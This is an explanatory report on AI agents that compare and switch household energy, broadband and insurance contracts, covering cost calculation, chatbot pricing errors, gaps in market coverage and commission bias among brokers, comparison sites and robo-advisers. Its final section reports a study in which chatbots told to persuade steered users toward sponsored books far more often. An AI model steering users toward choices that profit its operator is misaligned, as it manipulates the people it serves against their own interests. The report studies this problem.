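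An agent should compare broadband contracts by their cost over the whole period to which the user is committed, because they often last longer than a year and can become more expensive partway through. Say the Marlows sign an 18-month contract in December at £25 a month, with a £3 rise every April. That contract would cost £6 less in its first year than one fixed at £27.50 a month, but £3 more over the full 18 months. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, requires the comparison sites it accredits to rank deals by their cost across the whole contract, according to its *Choosing the best mobile, broadband and landline provider*. The agent also needs to search again when the contract ends. TelecomLead's *UK Broadband, Mobile and Pay-TV Customers Could Cut Monthly Bills* reports from Ofcom's data that customers whose contract has run out pay £7 to £9 a month more on average than those still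 in contract.

Service quality is harder to include in the calculation. Fuse Energy's fixed deals are regularly among the five cheapest, according to Which?'s *The energy suppliers that top our rankings for 2026*. Its customers rated it well overall, but it has no traditional telephone support and lost marks for communication. An agent can ask the household how much they would pay for telephone support. If Offer A lacked it and the Marlows would pay £1 a month for it, Offer B would be the better choice by 25p a year.

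By default, language models may give too much weight to star ratings. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 simulated shopping trials and found that the models treated customer ratings as nearly decisive, although ratings often correlate poorly with objective measures of quality. Regulators' complaint figures are an alternative, but they partly reflect price. Ofcom's *Latest telecoms and pay-TV complaints revealed* (2026) reports that mobile complaints went up after O2 and other providers announced price rises. An agent that has already included a price rise in the cost would count it twice if it also marked the provider down for those complaints.

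A cheap supplier may also fail, as many did in 2021. Suppose Offer A's supplier collapsed after six months and the Marlows went back to paying their old prices for the rest of the year. They would lose about £51, so the chance of failure would have to be about 23% to cancel out A's £11.75 advantage over B. But suppliers tend to fail when wholesale prices jump, and the replacement tariff could then cost far more than the Marlows' old one. In that case, a much smaller chance of failure would make B the better choice.

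### How well people choose for themselves

An agent can be useful by doing better than the household would have done, even if it doesn't find the cheapest tariff every time. On the evidence from British electricity, that is not a high standard. In *Do consumers switch to the best supplier?*, Wilson and Waddams Price (2010) studied two separate sets of data on people who had changed supplier purely to save money. Together these people captured less than half of the gains available to them, and at least 17% ended up worse off than if they had stayed. Offer B would give the Marlows 77% of the available gain, so an agent that always did that well would comfortably beat the average switcher.

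The time it takes to search might explain why people miss part of the gain, but not why some switch and end up paying more. The economists ruled out the explanation that people had misjudged how much electricity they would use, and also tested others, including mis-selling. The share who lost out depends somewhat on the method, since Wilson and Waddams Price's earlier working paper put it at 20 to 31%.

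More choice doesn't seem to help people choose better. *Irrationality in Consumers' Switching Decisions* (2005), by the same economists, found that people made better decisions in markets with fewer competitors. This is a good reason to give the job to software, which can work out the cost of a hundred tariffs as carefully as five. But the households in these studies were choosing in a market that the 2010 paper calls relatively simple and transparent. Time-of-use tariffs are harder for people to compare, and an agent needs more data to compare them.

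### How accurately language models compare contracts

Few people in Britain use AI to compare deals yet. Ofcom found that 8% of adult internet users had used an AI service for something to do with telecoms in the past year, and 3% had used one to compare prices, products or services (Jackson, 2026, *1 in 12 UK adults use AI to help manage their telecoms services*). Ofcom expects agents to choose a broadband deal and prepare the transaction for the user's approval, and thinks they may later monitor accounts and sign people up to better deals. Many people in the research still felt they would get the best deal by negotiating with a human.

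Ofcom's *Exploring what impact the adoption of AI could have* (2026), the source of these figures, concludes that the current rules give firms enough certainty for now but that transparency, accountability and meaningful consent are likely to cause problems soon. The figures measure how many people use AI, not whether it gives them the right answer. Complaints are also a poor guide to accuracy, because someone whose chatbot missed a cheaper deal would usually not know there was anything to complain about. Comms Council UK, a telecoms trade body, cited the small number of complaints Ofcom had seen so far about chatbots and hallucinations when it argued against new AI-specific rules.

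The most direct test of energy tariffs comes from Japan. In May 2026, Krashelge, which runs comparison sites for electricity, gas and internet services, asked ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) 200 questions about the best electricity company for a person living alone. PR Times' *ChatGPT 'Recommended Utility Company' Answers Tested 100 Times* (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered without first asking where the person lived or how much electricity they used, and named the same company first in 81 out of 100 answers. Even when the question included detailed conditions, only about 38% of the costs it quoted were correct. Krashelge judged that none of the answers was a safe basis for signing a contract.

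Krashelge competes with ChatGPT, so it had a reason to mark severely. Its results also suggest that picking the cheapest tariff may be easier than working out what each one costs, since only about 30% of the suggestions failed to match the lowest price. A model that overstated every tariff by £100 would still rank the cheapest first. But the Marlows' agent also has to work out how much they would save by switching, and overstating the cost of the alternatives would make staying look like a better deal than it is.

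Jenkin tested the free version of ChatGPT for Which? on 10 March 2026 (*Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*). Some of its errors were small, such as putting the average one-year fixed rate at 3.85% instead of 3.79%. Others would have cost a saver money. ChatGPT said that £25,000 could earn 4.5% at either Chase or Marcus, but Marcus was paying 3.75%, so a saver there would earn £187.50 less interest over a year. It also recommended Chase without mentioning that the rate would fall to 2.25% when a temporary bonus ended.

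ChatGPT also told Jenkin that the state-backed compensation scheme would protect savings up to £85,000 if a bank failed. The limit had risen to £120,000 three months earlier. ChatGPT repeated the old figure when asked again, and corrected itself only when Jenkin told it to reveal its source. OpenAI replied that models lack information about events after their training unless they use tools, and recommended turning on web search.

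Newer models seem better at declining to give a price when they don't have a reliable one. On 1 September 2026 Toolradar (2026), a software comparison company, asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash for the cheapest paid plan of 70 software products. The models gave the correct price in 43 of 210 answers and mostly declined to give one in the rest. When they did name a price, it was wrong 42% of the time, typically because it belonged to an old plan. An agent that declines can then look the price up, which reduces the risk of signing a contract based on an outdated price.

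With insurance, a model may rely on a rule of thumb instead of adding up the costs. *Can AI help you shop for health insurance* describes asking ChatGPT for help choosing an American health plan before a planned operation. ChatGPT advised that Bronze plans, which have low premiums and high charges for treatment, are usually a poor choice for someone expecting major surgery. The article points out that this ignores the premiums. A Bronze plan can still be cheaper if the customer saves more on premiums than they pay in extra charges. The same applies to home insurance, where a low premium may come with a large excess, the part of any claim that the customer has to pay.

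Most of these mistakes happened because the models used old prices, left out a charge or a later change of rate, or never asked about the household, not because they got the arithmetic wrong. An agent with a browser can avoid using old prices by checking the supplier's website, and a fixed formula makes it harder to forget a charge. Agents built this way could do far better than the chatbots in these tests.

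Testing agents properly would require a fixed market in which the researchers know the cheapest option. *WebMall* (2025) provides this for ordinary shopping, with four simulated shops that stay the same for every agent. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) uses these shops to compare different ways for agents to reach the web. The shops list 4,421 offers, and 26 of the 91 tasks require the agent to find the cheapest offer that meets the requirements. A version for energy would replace the shops with suppliers' tariffs, give each household a year of meter readings and an existing contract, and measure how many pounds more the agent's choice would cost than the cheapest option.

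Britain's Energy Demand Research Centre has set out to test at least three language models on choosing energy tariffs. Its paper *Quantifying prevalence of use and biases in energy-related advice* warns that trivial changes to a question, such as a different tone or number of decimal places, may change the advice. A good test would therefore put each case to the agent several times in different words.

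### Why an agent may not see the whole market

Suppose a third supplier has a tariff of 23p per kWh and 50p a day, but the Marlows' agent never finds it. After the exit fee, this tariff would save them £100 in the first year. The agent would report Offer A as the cheapest and calculate its regret as zero, when it is actually £48.25. It would also leave the contract alone because A saves less than £60, although the missing tariff would have justified a switch.

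The simplest reason an agent misses a tariff is that its source doesn't list it. This can easily happen with a British energy comparison site that lists only the suppliers that pay it. In May 2026 the Japanese comparison company ENECHANGE (2026) launched an app inside ChatGPT that asks about the user's home and then proposes electricity and gas plans. The proposals come from that one comparison service, though a user might think ChatGPT had searched the market. For broadband, an agent could start with a site accredited by Ofcom, which must be comprehensive and up to date. Even these sites can't list the discounts that a provider offers only when a customer threatens to leave.

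Companies can also block agents. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse in September 2026, saying Muse's access would violate Amazon's user agreements. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Amazon worries about the quality of the products Muse would pick and about losing its direct relationship with customers. Amazon also earns $68.6 billion a year from advertising, which Muse could bypass. The two companies were still negotiating in late November. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value".

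If other companies take the same view, an agent's coverage will depend on which deals its maker has made. An energy supplier that blocks agents may still have its prices listed on comparison sites, but the agent may be unable to get a quote for a particular household or send an application. A tariff the agent can't apply for is of little use to a family that has delegated the whole job.

Some American insurance businesses are letting AI agents shop for coverage, with conditions. PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026) reports that the comparison sites The Zebra and Insurify now let personal agents compare quotes. Buddy, another company, is giving early access to a system that lets agents get a quote, put the policy into force and pay for it. The insurer Lemonade is preparing its own system. An agent that can use only these channels will miss insurers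 that sell elsewhere. It can't look up those insurers' prices in a public list, because an insurance price depends on the customer's answers to the insurer's questions.

Sometimes the agent lacks data about the household itself. *Agentic AI and consumers* points to "smart data" schemes as a way to make this data easier to share. They would let people authorise an agent to use up-to-date records from different providers. Until such schemes cover energy, the Marlows' agent may have the family's total energy use for the year but not the half-hourly readings it needs to price a night tariff. It would then have to leave night tariffs out of the comparison or guess their cost, and it should tell the family which it did.

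### What the agent should disclose

If an agent is to disclose its limitations, as the CMA suggests, a general warning that "other deals may be available" isn't enough, because it would be equally true of an agent that had checked two suppliers and one that had checked fifty. The Marlows' agent might instead write:

> We compared 41 electricity tariffs at 9am today, using one comparison site and your supplier's website. The cheapest was Offer A. If you use 3,000 kWh over twelve months, switching to it would save you £51.75 after your £50 exit fee. We couldn't check Lapwing Energy because it blocks agents, or any night tariffs because we don't have your half-hourly readings. The comparison site lists only suppliers that pay it, and we don't know how many it leaves out. We haven't switched you because the saving is below your £60 minimum.

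The family could then check Lapwing's prices themselves or download their half-hourly readings. They could also correct the usage figure, which alone might take Offer A past the limit.

A switch can be worthwhile even if the agent hasn't seen every offer on the market. The agent needs only the old contract and the new one to work out the gain, and a £100 saving is worth having even if a £120 saving existed elsewhere. But the agent can't claim to have found the best deal. It should also be more careful about long contracts and high exit fees, which make it expensive for the user to move if a better offer turns up later.

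## How commissions have changed what brokers, comparison sites and robo-advisers recommend

An agent that has priced every offer correctly still has to pick one, and the company that runs it may earn more from some offers than from others. Suppose the company scores each offer like this:

Score = user's gain + w × commission

The weight w is how many pounds of the user's gain the company would give up to earn one more pound for itself. A completely loyal company has a weight of 0, and a company with a weight of 1 cares as much about its own money as about the user's.

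### How a commission outweighs a better offer

Offer A would save the Marlows £51.75 and Offer B would save them £40. Say A's supplier pays the company a £10 commission and B's supplier pays £40. With a weight of 0.2, A scores £53.75 and B scores £48, so the company still recommends the better offer. With a weight of 0.5, A scores £56.75 and B scores £60, so B wins. The recommendation changes where the weight equals the difference in savings divided by the difference in commissions, which is £11.75 ÷ £30, or about 0.39. (Once the £50 exit fee lapses, both savings rise by £50 and the tipping point stays the same.)

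The closer two offers are in value to the user, the less weight a company has to give its own commission before it recommends the worse one. If B were only £3 worse than A but paid £30 more in commission, a weight just above 0.1 would be enough. But steering a user between two offers can never cost them more than the weight times the difference in commission. With a weight of 0.5 and the same £30 difference, it would cost the Marlows at most £15. Halving either the weight or the difference in commission would halve that maximum.

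Commissions also favour switching over staying, since the company earns nothing when the household keeps its contract. With a £110 exit fee, switching to Offer A would leave the Marlows £8.25 worse off. If Offer A paid a £40 commission, the company would still recommend it if it gave commission a weight above 0.21.

A company can also skew its recommendations by leaving offers out of the search, setting sales targets for its staff, or owning one of the products it recommends, even if its software gives no weight to commissions.

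### When competition or suspicion protects the customer

Suppliers compete through commissions as well as prices. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) models two providers whose products suit different customers. An adviser knows more than the customer about which product fits, and cares about giving suitable advice and earning money. The adviser recommends the right product in a clear case, but the higher commission can decide the recommendation in a borderline one. If the two providers have the same costs, they end up offering equal commissions and the bias cancels out, although customers still pay for the commissions in the price.

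A provider with lower costs can afford a higher commission, so it wins more of the borderline customers. Inderst and Ottaviani argue that this can make the market more efficient, and that capping commissions or forcing advisers to disclose them can have unintended effects. Their argument depends on the adviser having some reason to give suitable advice. Disclosure is good policy if a broker's future reputation doesn't matter, according to *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, an account of the research in Kellogg Insight, which is published by the business school where Ottaviani taught.

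This defence of commissions is weaker for household energy. Electricity is the same whoever supplies it, so a supplier with low costs can win customers by cutting its price, which households can see and benefit from directly.

Customers fare better when they suspect that commissions affect the advice they get. A companion paper, *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012), compares these wary customers with naive ones, who believe the advice is impartial. Wary customers won't pay a high price because of a recommendation they distrust, which limits what providers can gain by paying commissions. With naive customers, providers can raise the price and give the adviser part of the increase. People who delegate their contracts so they can stop thinking about them may be wary at first, but are unlikely to stay wary for years.

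When an intermediary favours a seller, whether that seller treats customers better or worse depends on how it makes its money. De Cornière and Taylor (2019), in *A model of biased intermediation*, distinguish between congruent and conflicting payoffs. Payoffs are congruent when a better deal for the customer also makes each customer worth more to the seller. One possible example is a website that earns more from advertising when people use it more. Favouring such a seller gives it more reason to improve its service, and customers can end up better off than they would with impartial advice. Payoffs conflict when a better deal costs the seller money, as a lower price does. The favoured seller offers a worse deal because the intermediary sends it customers anyway. A fixed energy tariff belongs in this second group, so biased recommendations would probably raise its price.

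Competition between intermediaries doesn't necessarily bring commissions down. Edelman and Wright, in *Price Coherence*, examine markets where a product costs the same whether people buy it directly or through any intermediary. Buyers then choose the intermediary with the best rebates or service and ignore the fees it charges sellers. A household that avoids a comparison site may still pay for the site's commission through its tariff.

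### Life-insurance agents in India

The clearest evidence of commission-driven advice comes from field experiments in India. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2017), trained auditors posed as customers and asked life-insurance agents for advice. The auditors varied what they said they needed and what they said they already believed about insurance.

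The agents overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable products that paid them high commissions. These products were "strictly dominated", meaning that another available choice was better for the customer whatever happened. Whole-life insurance, for example, combines insurance with savings. A customer who instead bought cheaper fixed-term insurance and put the rest of the money in a bank would have the same protection and end up with more savings. *Competition, commission disclosure improve quality of advice* (2013), from the trade newsletter Cafemutual, reports that only 9% of agents gave suitable advice.

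Insurance agents also went along with what uninformed customers believed, even when it was wrong. An agent who contradicts a customer may lose the sale, so the customers who most need correcting are the least likely to get it. The agents seemed to focus on how much customers would pay in premiums rather than how much cover they needed.

Cafemutual reported that agents gave somewhat better advice when they faced competition. Disclosure was less successful. In a 2013 version of the paper, Anagol and colleagues found that when a rule made agents disclose their commission on one type of product, agents recommended other high-commission products that the rule didn't cover.

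These agents were selling complicated long-term products to people who often knew little about them, so the study is a poor guide to how often a British energy site misleads its customers. But it shows that professional pride alone isn't enough to keep advisers honest. Because one choice was better in every respect, the agents couldn't defend their advice as a matter of taste.

### Comparison sites and the offers they leave out

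The CMA's *Digital comparison tools* (2017) takes a fairly favourable view of British comparison sites, crediting them with saving people time and effort, particularly on household services that are complicated and not very interesting. Mystery shoppers made 478 assessments of 56 sites for the research, according to the CMA's *Consumer experiences*. They searched for particular products, recorded how each site presented the results, and compared its quotes with the suppliers' own.

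This method is good at catching wrong prices but less good at catching steering. A shopper can see that a site put an expensive offer first, but not what the site would earn from it. The CMA therefore also examined what sites told people about their income, any links to suppliers, whether they favoured any suppliers, and how much of the market they covered, as *How DCTs treat consumers* sets out. It asked sites to be clearer about these subjects, under principles that require a site to be clear, accurate, responsible and easy to use.

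The study also led the CMA to investigate contracts between comparison sites and insurers. In 2020 it fined Compare the Market £17.9 million over clauses that stopped home insurers from offering lower prices on rival sites. A rival that charged insurers less commission therefore couldn't attract customers through lower prices. The Competition Appeal Tribunal overturned the decision in 2022, finding that the CMA hadn't proved that the clauses harmed competition. The fine therefore doesn't establish that British households paid more, but the clauses are an example of the uniform pricing that Edelman and Wright describe.

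Commercial agreements limited how many electricity plans each partner retailer could upload to iSelect, an Australian comparison site, which restricted what it could recommend. Yet iSelect told visitors that it would compare every plan those retailers offered and recommend the most suitable or competitive one. *iSelect to pay $8.5 million for misleading consumers comparing energy plans*, from the Australian competition regulator (ACCC), reports that about 38% of people who compared plans on iSelect between November 2016 and December 2018 might have found a cheaper one elsewhere. iSelect also failed to make clear that some preferred retailers' cheaper plans were available only through its call centre.

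The 38% figure is an estimate of how many people might have done better, and it doesn't give their average loss. It also doesn't show that iSelect ranked the plans dishonestly. A site could apply a weight of zero to every plan on its list and still give biased advice, if its contracts had already kept better plans off the list. Anyone checking only the ranking would miss this. (The hotel site Trivago did have a biased ranking, as an Australian court found in a separate case.)

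iSelect made an ordinary mistake too. Between March 2017 and November 2019, errors in its website and call-centre code understated the cost of some plans by up to A$140 a quarter, and it gave the wrong price to almost 5,000 people. The company admitted both failures and agreed to the A$8.5 million penalty. It earned a commission when someone bought a plan, so an error that made plans look cheaper could bring in money. A company in that position has less reason to look for such an error than for one that makes every plan seem too expensive.

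### Energy brokers and the price per unit

Small businesses in Britain often use brokers to arrange their energy contracts. Ofgem's *Third-Party Intermediaries market review* (2026) explains that the supplier usually adds the broker's commission to the customer's bill and then passes it on to the broker. A customer who thinks the advice is free may be paying for it through the price of each unit of electricity.

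Expert Tooling and Automation, a British manufacturer, hired the broker Utilitywise in 2015. The broker said it would act in the company's best interests and save it money. It arranged a five-year contract with the supplier Engie at 17.82p per kWh during the day and 15.598p at night. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Expert Tooling and Automation Limited v Engie Power Limited* (2025) records that 5.6p of each price was commission. That was 31% of the day rate and came to an estimated £112,000 over the contract, of which Engie paid Utilitywise £89,000 at the start.

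A Utilitywise employee had mentioned to the customer that the firm got "a commission from the supplier" and asked whether that was okay. The customer said yes. Two of the customer's employees assumed that Engie would cover the commission as part of its own costs, and nobody told the customer how large it was. Utilitywise proposed its own commission rate when it asked Engie for a quote, and Engie had to agree to it. In this arrangement each extra pound of commission costs the customer a pound, so a broker with a weight above 1 gains by adding as much commission as the customer will accept.

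The upfront payments may also have encouraged Utilitywise to sign contracts early. In May 2016, a few weeks after the first contract began, it committed Expert Tooling to another starting in April 2021. By the end of November 2017, Expert Tooling had contracts running to March 2023. Utilitywise signed the first three of the five contracts itself, much as a switching agent would. The court's account doesn't establish that commission caused the early signings, and fixing a price early can protect a business. The later contracts may have been cheap, since wholesale prices rose sharply in 2021. But Utilitywise couldn't have known that in 2016, and it expected a payment when each contract was signed.

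Engie also offered Utilitywise a bonus of up to £5 million in 2015 and £6.5 million in 2016 for bringing in enough new customers. Utilitywise would have to return money if it missed its targets. Expert Tooling's contracts fell outside this scheme. Under such a scheme, the next customer could be worth far more than the usual commission to a broker just short of its target, so a broker can have a strong incentive to sign up customers even when its average commission is modest.

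Customers may be satisfied with their broker because they can't see what they have lost. The UK government's *Regulating third-party intermediaries (TPIs) in the retail energy market* (2025) cites research in which 73% of British businesses were satisfied with their broker. It also reports evidence of hidden commissions and of brokers that sought quotes only from favoured suppliers. Some brokers' owners or managers allegedly had connections to suppliers. Competition between brokers has not stopped this, although Ofgem estimates that more than 2,000 energy intermediaries could be operating.

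The government found some evidence of auto-switching services that moved household customers to earn a commission rather than to help them, but judged this problem rarer and less costly than the harm to small businesses. Ofgem is more cautious because its earlier work focused on businesses, so it has limited evidence about households. It plans to publish the results of a wider review this winter.

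### Who owes the customer loyalty

The law treats a hidden commission much more severely if the recipient is a fiduciary, someone who has undertaken to act for another person with single-minded loyalty. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court decided that car dealers who arrange loans for their customers are not normally fiduciaries.

The UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another (Res) v Close Brothers Limited (App)* (2025) concerned customers who bought cars on credit. The lenders had paid the dealers commissions that the customers knew little or nothing about. The customers argued that these payments were bribes. The court disagreed, because everyone could see that the dealer was trying to sell a car at a profit. Even an offer to find the best loan wasn't a promise to put the customer's interests first. The dealer also had no authority to take out a loan on the customer's behalf.

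One customer, Marcus Johnson, won on a different ground. The lender had paid the dealer a commission equal to 25% of the amount he borrowed, or 55% of the total cost of his credit. His documents said that the dealer chose from a panel of lenders, but not that this lender had the right of first refusal. The court held that his relationship with the lender was unfair under the Consumer Credit Act, and ordered the lender to pay him the commission with interest. That part of the Act covers credit agreements, so it wouldn't help the Marlows with an electricity contract.

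Expert Tooling had a stronger claim to its broker's loyalty than a car buyer has to a dealer's. The broker, Utilitywise, offered advice as a separate service, said it would act in the customer's interests and signed contracts on the customer's behalf. The trial judge held that Utilitywise was a fiduciary, and Engie didn't challenge that finding on appeal. The Court of Appeal still rejected the claim against Engie because there was no evidence that Engie had been dishonest, according to Gowling WLG's *Supreme Court allows appeal in landmark energy commission case*. After the car-finance ruling, the two sides agreed that Expert Tooling's appeal to the UK Supreme Court should succeed, and the court gave judgment for the company in its *Decision on allowing the appeal*. Expert Tooling won the full amount of the secret commission, as Wilberforce Chambers' *Supreme Court allows appeal in Expert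 Tooling and Automation Ltd v Engie* (2026) reports.

The Supreme Court gave no detailed reasons that would settle other energy cases, because the parties agreed on the outcome. Lawyers quoted in Legal Futures' *Supreme Court boosts consumer firms eyeing business energy claims* disagree about how many customers could prove that their broker was a fiduciary. There is a similar question about mortgage brokers, and Finch (2026) notes in *Fiduciary duties and mortgage brokers post-Hopcraft v Close Brothers* that arguments for their having a fiduciary duty are much older than the car-finance cases.

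A company that runs a switching agent looks more like Utilitywise than a car dealer, because its service is finding and signing contracts. But the Supreme Court also said that judges must consider the agreement's terms, and that a customer can't readily assume loyalty from a business with an obvious financial interest in the deal. A company could try to avoid a duty of loyalty by stating in its terms that it earns a cut of each transaction and doesn't promise to act only for the user. Such a statement might weaken the company's legal duty to the user even as it makes the company more open.

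New regulation may matter more to households than this case law. The government intends Ofgem to regulate businesses that arrange energy contracts, with powers to fine them, make them compensate customers or exclude them from the market. It originally proposed a separate category for AI, but now plans to regulate AI services according to what they do. An agent that arranged the Marlows' energy contract would presumably face the same rules as a human broker. The Energy Independence Bill, which covers brokers and comparison sites, reached Parliament on 4 November 2026 (End Fuel Poverty Coalition, *Energy Independence Bill introduced into Parliament*, 2026). It had its second reading, the first main debate, on 2 December (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Energy Secretary to protect Britain from “broken” energy system*, 2026).

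### Robo-advisers that earned money without a sales commission

Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser run by the American broker Charles Schwab, was advertised as having no advisory fee, but it put between 6% and about 29% of each client's portfolio in cash. Schwab's own bank held the cash, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid the clients. A ban on commissions wouldn't have prevented this problem, because Schwab's profit on the cash came from interest.

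From 2015 to 2018, Schwab told clients that a disciplined method for building portfolios determined how much cash they held. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Schwab's own data showed the cash would leave clients with less money under most market conditions, for the same amount of risk. The SEC's enforcement director said the amount of cash depended on how much money the company wanted to make. In June 2022, Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to settle the SEC's case, without admitting or denying the findings.

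Suppose a client has $100,000 with the service, including $10,000 in cash, and the bank earns two percentage points more on that cash than it pays the client. Schwab makes $200 a year, the same as it would from a 0.2% fee on the whole account. The client may also miss out on higher returns from shares or bonds. Holding some cash can be sensible, so a client couldn't have told from the portfolio how much of the cash was there for Schwab's benefit.

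Wealthfront, another American robo-adviser, favoured its own product. In early 2018 it launched a risk parity fund, which spreads risk across types of investment and uses borrowing or similar methods to raise returns. It put existing clients with large enough accounts into the fund unless they opted out, and could move up to 20% of their portfolio there. The fund charged 0.5% a year, on top of Wealthfront's usual 0.25% advisory fee, so a client with $200,000 could have $40,000 in the fund and pay another $200 a year. Wealthfront halved the fund's fee after clients complained.

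Wealthfront may have believed that risk parity would improve clients' portfolios, and other investment firms already used the strategy. But a human salesperson would have had to persuade clients one at a time, while Wealthfront could decide once for thousands of people, most of whom had chosen a robo-adviser so that they wouldn't have to study its investments.

For a switching agent, the "commission" in the formula therefore has to include everything the agent's maker earns from a choice. If the Marlows' agent moved their savings to a bank its maker owned, the maker could profit without receiving a commission.

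### What disclosure can and can't do

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested the effect of telling customers about an adviser's conflict of interest in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). In their experiment, people guessed how much money was in a jar of coins, after getting a suggestion from an adviser who had a better look at the jar. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. Some of the guessers whose advisers benefited from high guesses learned about the conflict.

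Advisers who earned more for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those whose conflict was disclosed suggested about $24. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were worse than those of guessers who weren't told. Cain and colleagues suggested that disclosure may make advisers feel free to exaggerate because they have given fair warning. Advisers may also exaggerate to offset the discount they expect.

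Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure works better. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and those who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it. *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, found that people can feel pressure to follow advice they distrust, because refusing would suggest they think the adviser is dishonest. This pressure was weaker when people could decide in private or change their minds later. Someone who reads an agent's email at home can do both, so the pressure should be weaker with software than with a salesperson in person.

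Disclosing commissions can also mislead customers. In 2004, Lacko and Pappalardo, economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, tested mortgage disclosures on more than 500 recent borrowers. When the forms showed the broker's compensation, more people chose the more expensive of two loans, because they focused on what the broker earned instead of what the loan would cost them.

The British cases show that vague disclosure achieves little. Expert Tooling's employee agreed to a commission without knowing that it made up almost a third of the day rate. According to Gowling WLG, a fiduciary who says only that a commission "may be paid" hasn't legally obtained the customer's informed consent. Ofgem has since required suppliers to show business customers the commissions included in their bills. Which?'s *Ofgem Call for Input on the Third-Party Intermediaries market review* argues that Ofgem should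 consider making intermediaries disclose their commissions and supplier connections upfront.

For the Marlows, the most useful disclosure would be "Offer B costs you £11.75 more than Offer A and pays us £30 more." It would show them how much extra they would pay and give them a reason to question the recommendation, but only if they read it. The sixth term of their mandate already requires the agent to report the cheapest tariff it rejected, but not what the company would have earned from it.

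### Changing how the company earns its money

The alternative is to remove the reason for bias. The table shows what the company would earn from each choice under four ways of paying it. It assumes the Marlows' exit fee has lapsed, so Offer A saves them £101.75 a year and Offer B saves them £90. The commissions, subscription and percentage are illustrative.

| How the company earns money | If they stay | Offer A | Offer B | What it still has reason to do |
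|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different commissions | £0 | £10 | £40 | Recommend B |
| Equal commissions of £25 | £0 | £25 | £25 | Switch too often and leave out suppliers that don't pay |
| Subscription of £30 a year | £30 | £30 | £30 | Do too little, or look busy |
| 20% of the saving | £0 | £20.35 | £18.00 | Exaggerate savings and take risks with the user's money |

Equal commissions remove any reason to choose B over A. But as at Look After My Bills, the company still earns nothing if it picks a supplier that doesn't pay commission or if the family doesn't switch. It also earns double if it switches them twice in a year. The Marlows' £60 minimum saving prevents most pointless switches if the company calculates the saving honestly.

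"Equal" commission also needs a definition. If a company gets a fixed sum per contract, it earns more from several short contracts than from one long one. A commission on each unit of energy rewards long contracts and heavy use, and if the supplier pays it in advance, the company has the same reason to sign contracts early as Utilitywise did. The company could instead earn a small amount for each month the customer stays with a supplier, but then it would lose that income by moving them to a supplier that doesn't pay commission.

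With a subscription, the company earns the same whichever offer it picks, and even if the family stays put, so it can recommend staying without losing income. But the family may then wonder what they are paying for, and a company worried about cancellations might make small, visible switches to prove that it is working. One that expects customers to forget about the subscription could save money by hardly searching at all. A fee of £30 a year would also take more than half of the £51.75 that Offer A saves the Marlows while their exit fee still applies.

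A subscription removes bias only if it is the company's sole source of income. A firm that charges £30 a year but also accepts commissions still has the same reason to recommend Offer B. Schwab's case suggests also asking how a free service makes its money.

Taking a share of the saving comes closest to giving the company and the user the same goal, because the company earns more from A than from B. But this can fail if the contract defines the saving badly. Suppose the Marlows have moved to Offer A, which costs £920.75 a year, and the agent finds a tariff at £915. Switching again would save them £5.75. But if the company measures the saving against their original £1,022.50 contract, it can report £107.50 and charge £21.50. The switch looks like a success, but the family ends up £15.75 worse off. Measuring the saving against their current contract would cut the fee to £1.15.

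That change creates a smaller problem. If the current contract sets the baseline, the company benefits when that contract's price jumps after a year, because it can then charge for moving the family to another one. This gives it a reason to prefer a cheap introductory deal to one with a steady price. Such a deal may suit the Marlows while the agent is monitoring their contracts, but they would be stuck with the higher price if the service paused.

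The company may also gamble if it shares the gains but not the losses. Suppose one tariff will certainly save the Marlows £50, while a night tariff has an even chance of saving them £120 or costing them £80, depending on when they use electricity. The certain saving earns the company £10. The night tariff earns it either £24 or nothing, an average of £12, so the company prefers it, even though it would save the Marlows only £20 on average. The company could remove this incentive by refunding 20% of any loss, which would cut its average income from the night tariff to £4. But it would have to wait for a year of bills to calculate the fee, and both sides would need to agree on what the old contract would have cost.

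A company could also charge a subscription and pass every commission on to the user. The commission would then count towards the family's savings and could change which offer is best. With the exit fee gone, Offer B would be worth £130 to the Marlows in the first year and Offer A £111.75, before subtracting the subscription, so B would be the better choice. The drawback, as Edelman and Wright point out, is that if many people choose whichever intermediary pays the biggest rebates, suppliers face higher fees and recover them through prices that everyone pays, including households that have never used an agent.

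## How AI agents behave when someone else pays for the recommendation

A company that ranks offers with a formula can decide exactly how much weight to give its own commission, but it has less control when a language model chooses. If the company instructs the model to favour certain suppliers, it can't know in advance how much extra the model will let the user pay for their offers. The company also decides which offers the model sees, and suppliers can word their listings to make the model more likely to pick them.

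Researchers have tested each of these ways a recommendation can become biased, but almost always with one-off purchases such as books, flights and headphones. Some of the results apply to energy contracts better than others, because a household keeps a contract for a year or more and every supplier's electricity is the same.

### When the company tells the agent to sell

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how well a chatbot can sell to real people. The 2,012 participants, all frequent e-book readers, browsed a catalogue of Kindle books and each chose one to receive afterwards. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to promote as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. One group used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running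 on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2.

| Method of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
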